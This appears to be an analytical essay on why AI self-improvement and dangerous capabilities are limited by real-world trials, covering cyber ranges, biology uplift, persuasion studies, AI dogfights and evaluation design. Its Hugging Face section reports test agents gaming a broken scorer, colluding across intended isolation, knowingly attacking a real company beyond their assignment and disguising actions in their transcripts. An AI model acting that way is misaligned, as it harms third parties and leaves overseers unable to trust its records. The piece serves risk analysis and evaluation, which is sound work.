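The value of f may not be stable. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues, partly by analogy with Amdahl's law, that AI systems are helping to improve AI but that this will not lead to a sudden takeoff. One Interconnects reader asked whether the friction it describes was fixed or "just today's bottleneck".

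### What could move the limit

Better transfer between tasks would reduce N. If the laboratory procedure needed 20 real trials instead of 200, the total would fall from 72 days to 63. Learning the joint operation would still take more than five years, because even one round takes that long. Cotra looked for a good measure of how efficiently models learn new things but did not find one, partly because outsiders don't know what a model has already seen in training. One test gave a model a phrasebook for a language missing from its training data but did not measure whether the model became fluent. The Robot Report (2026) describes a robot model that learns faster by learning across different robot bodies, but this transfer is much narrower than the kind Cotra has in mind.

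Copies of a system could also share what they learn at work, which would increase k. When one surgeon learns from a mistake, other surgeons may never hear of it, but a developer can train a model on one copy's mistake and update every copy. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario written by forecasters, companies retrain their models every week, and later every day, on more and more data from real jobs, according to a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site.

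In practice, a company can learn from deployment only where customers use its systems and agree to share the data. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan calls this a feedback loop between adoption and innovation, and argues that slow adoption therefore slows innovation. Tian's *A Data-Driven Explanation* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that deployment of AI agents was still in single digits across almost all business functions. Programming seems to be the main exception, so shared learning may speed up software work well before it helps with other jobs.

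AI could also build the simulators. If it cut the building time from 60 days to 6, the laboratory procedure would take 18 days instead of 72, while the joint operation would still take ten years. Direct evidence is scarce. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues (2026) noted in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that the instructions ran to thousands of lines and that Google had not released the code, so others could not check whether the agents had copied existing work. They still accepted that agents can make progress on some tasks for very long periods. Such agents could probably write much of a simulator's code, but someone would still have to measure the tissue or towel being simulated.

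More robots and laboratories would also increase k. Doubling the number of parallel trials would cut the laboratory procedure's waiting time from ten days to five. Deloitte projects that robot shipments will double to a million a year by 2030, but many of these robots will repeat one industrial job, and their owners bought them for production rather than experiments. The Robot Report says companies have struggled to get robots other than vacuum cleaners into homes, which are among the most varied places to practise. Automated laboratories can run experiments day and night, but cells still take days to grow.

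Much current disagreement is about whether faster AI research would overcome these limits. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli (2026) replied in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that their new evidence concerned only the automation of AI research and did not show whether systems would still need slowly collected data from other fields.

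Tadepalli's objection seems right about the evidence, though it does not show that the bottleneck exists. Better research could produce systems that learn from far fewer examples or find early signs of success that people have missed, but it could not remove the wait for a result that takes five years to appear.

### Were forecasts also too slow for physical and social skills?

If most forecasters have underestimated AI, they may also be overestimating these limits. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In late 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but it seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on the difficult mathematics test FrontierMath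 by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. AI companies' revenue also grew faster than most forecasters expected.

Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI found that median forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and fairly close on several other tests, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

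Todd's clearest examples come from mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers quickly. Forecasts of physical skills, by contrast, have often been too optimistic. In 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made predictions with specific dates about self-driving cars and robots, which he reviews every year. According to *The Overestimate*, an article on thesythesis.ai, his forecasts were pessimistic but still turned out to be too optimistic. The article attributes this to how slowly society changes its infrastructure, so Brooks's record may reflect the pace of adoption more than how quickly machines learn.

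An older survey shows the same contrast between kinds of task. Researchers asked 352 AI experts when machines would be able to do tasks such as writing school essays and folding laundry. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that AI had learned to write the essays but not fold the laundry.

One current forecast will provide a better test of driving. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster with an excellent record predicts that driverless cars will provide 2.2% of ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert predicts 7.3%. If the experts are right, he will have underestimated progress in a physical skill as well, though regulation and the number of cars on the road will also affect the result.

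There is much less of a record to check for social skills. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that in one well-known set of tests, the most anyone was persuaded to give up was a £20 bonus. The money went to charity, and many people might have donated it anyway.

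## Which dangerous capabilities can be practised in simulation

Wrong forecasts matter most for skills that could do serious harm. A dangerous capability is one that removes a real obstacle to such harm, and how much it removes depends on the user. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes each would-be attacker as partway up a ladder whose rungs include money, expertise, materials and access. AI can supply missing rungs. An explanation of uranium enrichment is little use to someone without centrifuges, but it might save time for a state that has them.

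The table answers four questions about the main candidates. The answers are rough because each capability covers both easy and hard tasks.

| Capability | How faithful can practice be? | How fast is feedback? | Can success be checked? | What physical access does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | High for software, lower for defenders and users | Minutes to days | Usually | Little beyond a network connection |
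| Biological misuse | Good for planning, poor for living material | Days to weeks | Mostly by real experiment | Materials, equipment and a laboratory |
| Mass persuasion | Low, because simulated people are unrealistic | Minutes for opinions, months for behaviour | Opinions yes, votes hardly | None, but it needs an audience |
| Fraud | Low, for the same reason | Minutes to weeks | Yes, the money arrives or it doesn't | Little, apart from a way to receive money |
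| Autonomous weapons | High for flight, lower for sensors and enemies | Seconds in simulation | Flying yes, choosing targets much less | Vehicles, weapons and test ranges |
| Automated AI research | High, because the experiments are programs | Minutes to months | Scores yes, choice of question no | A great deal of computing power |

Cyberattack is the capability best suited to practice in simulation, because a practice network can run the same software as a real one. AI research is almost as well suited, although models are still poor at judging which research proposals are worth pursuing. The table includes AI research because speeding it up could make all the other capabilities arrive sooner.

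### A hardened network with nobody watching

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and its builders had deliberately included a way to break in.

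On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest range so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its builders planted no route in, and experts reviewed its security design. The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems. These were the results, with median times and costs from Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*:

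| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models did original security research and built some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. OpenAI gives its highest cyber rating, Critical, to models that meet either of two conditions. One is that the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. AISI believes its results support this rating for both models.

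Zero Energy still differed from a well-defended company in important ways. It had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error let the models reach internal systems that the designers had meant to be inaccessible at the start. The builders had turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search through. AISI had the models' safeguards against hacking switched off, so it cautions in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance in public use.

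The missing security team may be the biggest difference, but having one doesn't guarantee safety. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had human testers attack two organisations at the same time. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one organisation disconnected the affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded. The testers still took control of the Windows network at both. A median run of 15.4 hours would give an alert team plenty of time to notice GPT-6.2 Astra, but Zero Energy could not test whether a team would do so.

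GPT-6 Astra's results on real software and hardware were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. The model solved none of the "elite" challenges, the most difficult category.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents used some of these skills against a real company without anyone intending it. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

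Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They were trying to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Agents recognized the attack was outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

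Their skill evidently did not depend on the target being artificial. This test also differed from Zero Energy because the agents could reach the internet and share discoveries. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Testing agents one at a time could therefore understate what many can do together.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained actions that the agents had disguised. METR found only small trials of such disguises, but it could not rule out having missed more elaborate ones. If a system can alter the record of its own test, that record may mislead even a careful reader.

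### Why novices are not the whole biological risk

The Active Site trial found no clear benefit from AI for novices, but models have improved since then, and its results provide little evidence about people who already have some training. Many of the trial's novices followed bad advice, which experts can recognize. A model that is right most of the time could therefore be useful to an expert well before a novice can rely on it, so a trial on novices could detect the danger late.

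Novices still matter because there are so many of them. Suppose there are 1,500 people without advanced training in biology for every person with it, and harmful intentions are equally rare in both groups. Novices are then the larger risk unless an expert is more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. Past cases suggest that harmful intentions may not be equally rare in both groups. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific degrees working on biological weapons, and the FBI concluded that an army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

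The main counterargument is that biology remains physical work, whoever does it. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus. If 10% would have succeeded with the internet alone, about 34% would have succeeded with the model. But a written procedure doesn't supply the materials, and nobody in the study had to make their procedure work.

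Experts also face physical limits. In 2026, researchers used AI models to design thousands of possible genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 were viable. CSIS points out that this took expert researchers, specially trained models and extensive laboratory work.

This is good evidence that AI has not made laboratories unnecessary, but it is less reassuring about people who already work in them. They have the equipment and manual skill that novices lack, so missing knowledge may account for more of what limits them. Controls on materials, such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders, could still stop some of them.

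### Persuasion experiments need people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments on AI persuasion. It tested how much 19 language models could change the views of nearly 77,000 British adults on more than 700 political issues. The average conversation moved people's agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. Combining the most persuasive training and instructions raised the estimate to 15.9 points. Around two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

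Further training with real people increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. The researchers recorded more than 50,000 conversations with participants and trained a second model to predict which replies would change someone's mind. The persuading model then drafted several replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as GPT-4o. The more persuasive versions also tended to make more false claims, as one would expect when a model is rewarded for changing opinions.

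*Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary models instructed to argue for a candidate. In the United States, a conversation moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, conversations moved opposition voters about 10 points.

In both studies, researchers paid people to take part in a conversation. A campaign cannot pay a whole electorate, and most unpaid voters would probably close the chat. CSIS similarly argues that AI can mass-produce propaganda but that political influence also requires an audience. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that models can change opinions in conversation, but much weaker evidence that they can swing an election.

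Simulated people would be a poor substitute for these participants if they are as agreeable as the simulated customers in the negotiation research. But a company whose chatbot talks to millions of people could gather real reactions without recruiting anyone. Fraudsters can also learn from real targets, and they know a message worked as soon as someone pays. Police might see the results, though many victims never report a fraud, and failed messages usually leave nothing to investigate.

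### From simulated dogfights to a real fighter

There is little public information about AI weapons, and the best-documented case is air combat. In August 2020, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a contest between AI pilots in a simulator. The winner, built by the company Heron Systems, had trained by reinforcement learning. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five rounds to none.

The simulator made this easier than real combat. It gave the AI its opponent's exact position, which a real pilot has to work out from sensors and eyesight. The AI also won with head-on gun attacks that the US Air Force bans in training because the aircraft could collide. In simulation, a collision has no consequences unless the designers penalize it.

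DARPA's next project put AI pilots into the X-62A, a modified F-16. They first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots were on board but did not have to take over during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

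As with racing drones, most of the practice took place in simulation, and a small number of real flights corrected the result. The dogfights show that AI can fly such an aircraft safely in close combat, but DARPA did not publish who won, so they don't show that AI fights better than a person. The dogfights also did not test whether AI can tell an enemy from a civilian, which depends on sensors and circumstances that are harder to simulate than flight.

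Three years passed between the simulated victory and the real dogfights. Some of that time went into making the software safe enough for a crewed aircraft. A military willing to lose uncrewed aircraft could move faster, and would have little reason to announce its progress.

### How much warning there would be

When a skill needs real trials, learning is slower and other people have a chance to notice the skill developing. Self-driving cars crashed on public roads, and persuasion researchers had to recruit thousands of participants. A model that practises on copies of computer networks can fail a million times without anyone outside the company knowing. The speed-limit argument is therefore least reassuring for skills that need few real trials.

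Real trials do not guarantee a prompt warning. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. It told the public two days later. In response to the discovery, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve security, and restarted one large training run only on 28 August. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

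Tests can give earlier warning, but an end-to-end test may show nothing until a model is close to success. The Last Ones had 32 steps. If every step has the same independent chance of success and the model cannot retry, its chances of finishing are:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99.5% | 85% |

This exaggerates the effect because real models can often retry, but it shows how modest improvements can look like a sudden leap. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all the attempts it completed. On Irregular's medium challenges, the same two models scored 15% and 30%. Counting completed steps shows progress earlier. According to AISI, when Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones, the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already completing an average of 16 steps.

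The tests also take time to build. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded the projection. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, which at the 4.7-month rate is long enough for the length of tasks that models can complete to more than double.

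Publishing the results adds a further delay. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model and published its own Critical rating on 17 November, but AISI's results came out two weeks later.

Harm may take even longer to appear. In June 2026, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain and three other countries warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. In September, software companies were fixing flaws at record rates, but experts had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used only known weaknesses,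 according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

There were some months of warning in this case, but the early tests did not predict the form the attacks took. The attackers combined cheap, openly available models with existing hacking software, and did not need the original research that the Astra models did on Zero Energy.

Defenders can also use the time between a capability appearing in the best models and spreading to models that anyone can download. In 2025, downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber ability. AISI later found a smaller gap, though it cautions that downloadable models may take longer to match the most recent advances. Defenders who learn of a new capability when it first appears may therefore have less than half a year before it becomes much harder to control.

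### What better tests would measure

An evaluation is itself a simulation, so it has a sim-to-real gap. Zero Energy probably overstated how easily the models could attack a company with alert defenders. It may also have understated their ability, since they might do more with a larger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding them. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time. That description fits the models' ability on this range better than the danger to real networks, which defenders could reduce.

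The most useful addition to a cyber range would be a security team that tries to stop the model. Evaluators could then measure how often the model succeeds before the team shuts it out. The next version of Zero Energy will start some runs outside the network and others with a foothold inside, to separate two questions that the setup error mixed together, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). It would also help to compare models with human testers on the same range, and then compare the testers' results there with their results in authorized tests of real organisations. This would give some idea of the range's sim-to-real gap without letting a model attack a real organisation.

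For biology, the missing measurement is how much AI helps people with experience. Experts differ greatly, which makes it hard to compare one group with another. Evaluators could avoid much of this problem by having each expert do two harmless tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, in random order. Let b be the standard deviation in ability between people and w the standard deviation in one person's results from task to task. With N people in total, the variance of the estimated benefit is

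4(b² + w²)/N

if half of them use AI and half do not, but only

2w²/N

if everyone does both. If b is twice w, the second design needs a tenth as many people for the same precision. This assumes that AI helps everyone equally and that the first task does not affect the second. Repeating such a study with each generation of models would show whether the benefit is growing before novices can succeed.

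For persuasion, researchers need to measure what people do as well as what they say, and how many would listen without being paid. Developers could disclose how much a model's persuasiveness depends on data from real conversations. If simulated people became good enough to replace those conversations, persuasion would move much closer to cyberattack in the table. Researchers could test this directly by training one model on simulated people and another on real people, then comparing how well the two models persuade people who weren't involved in training either one.
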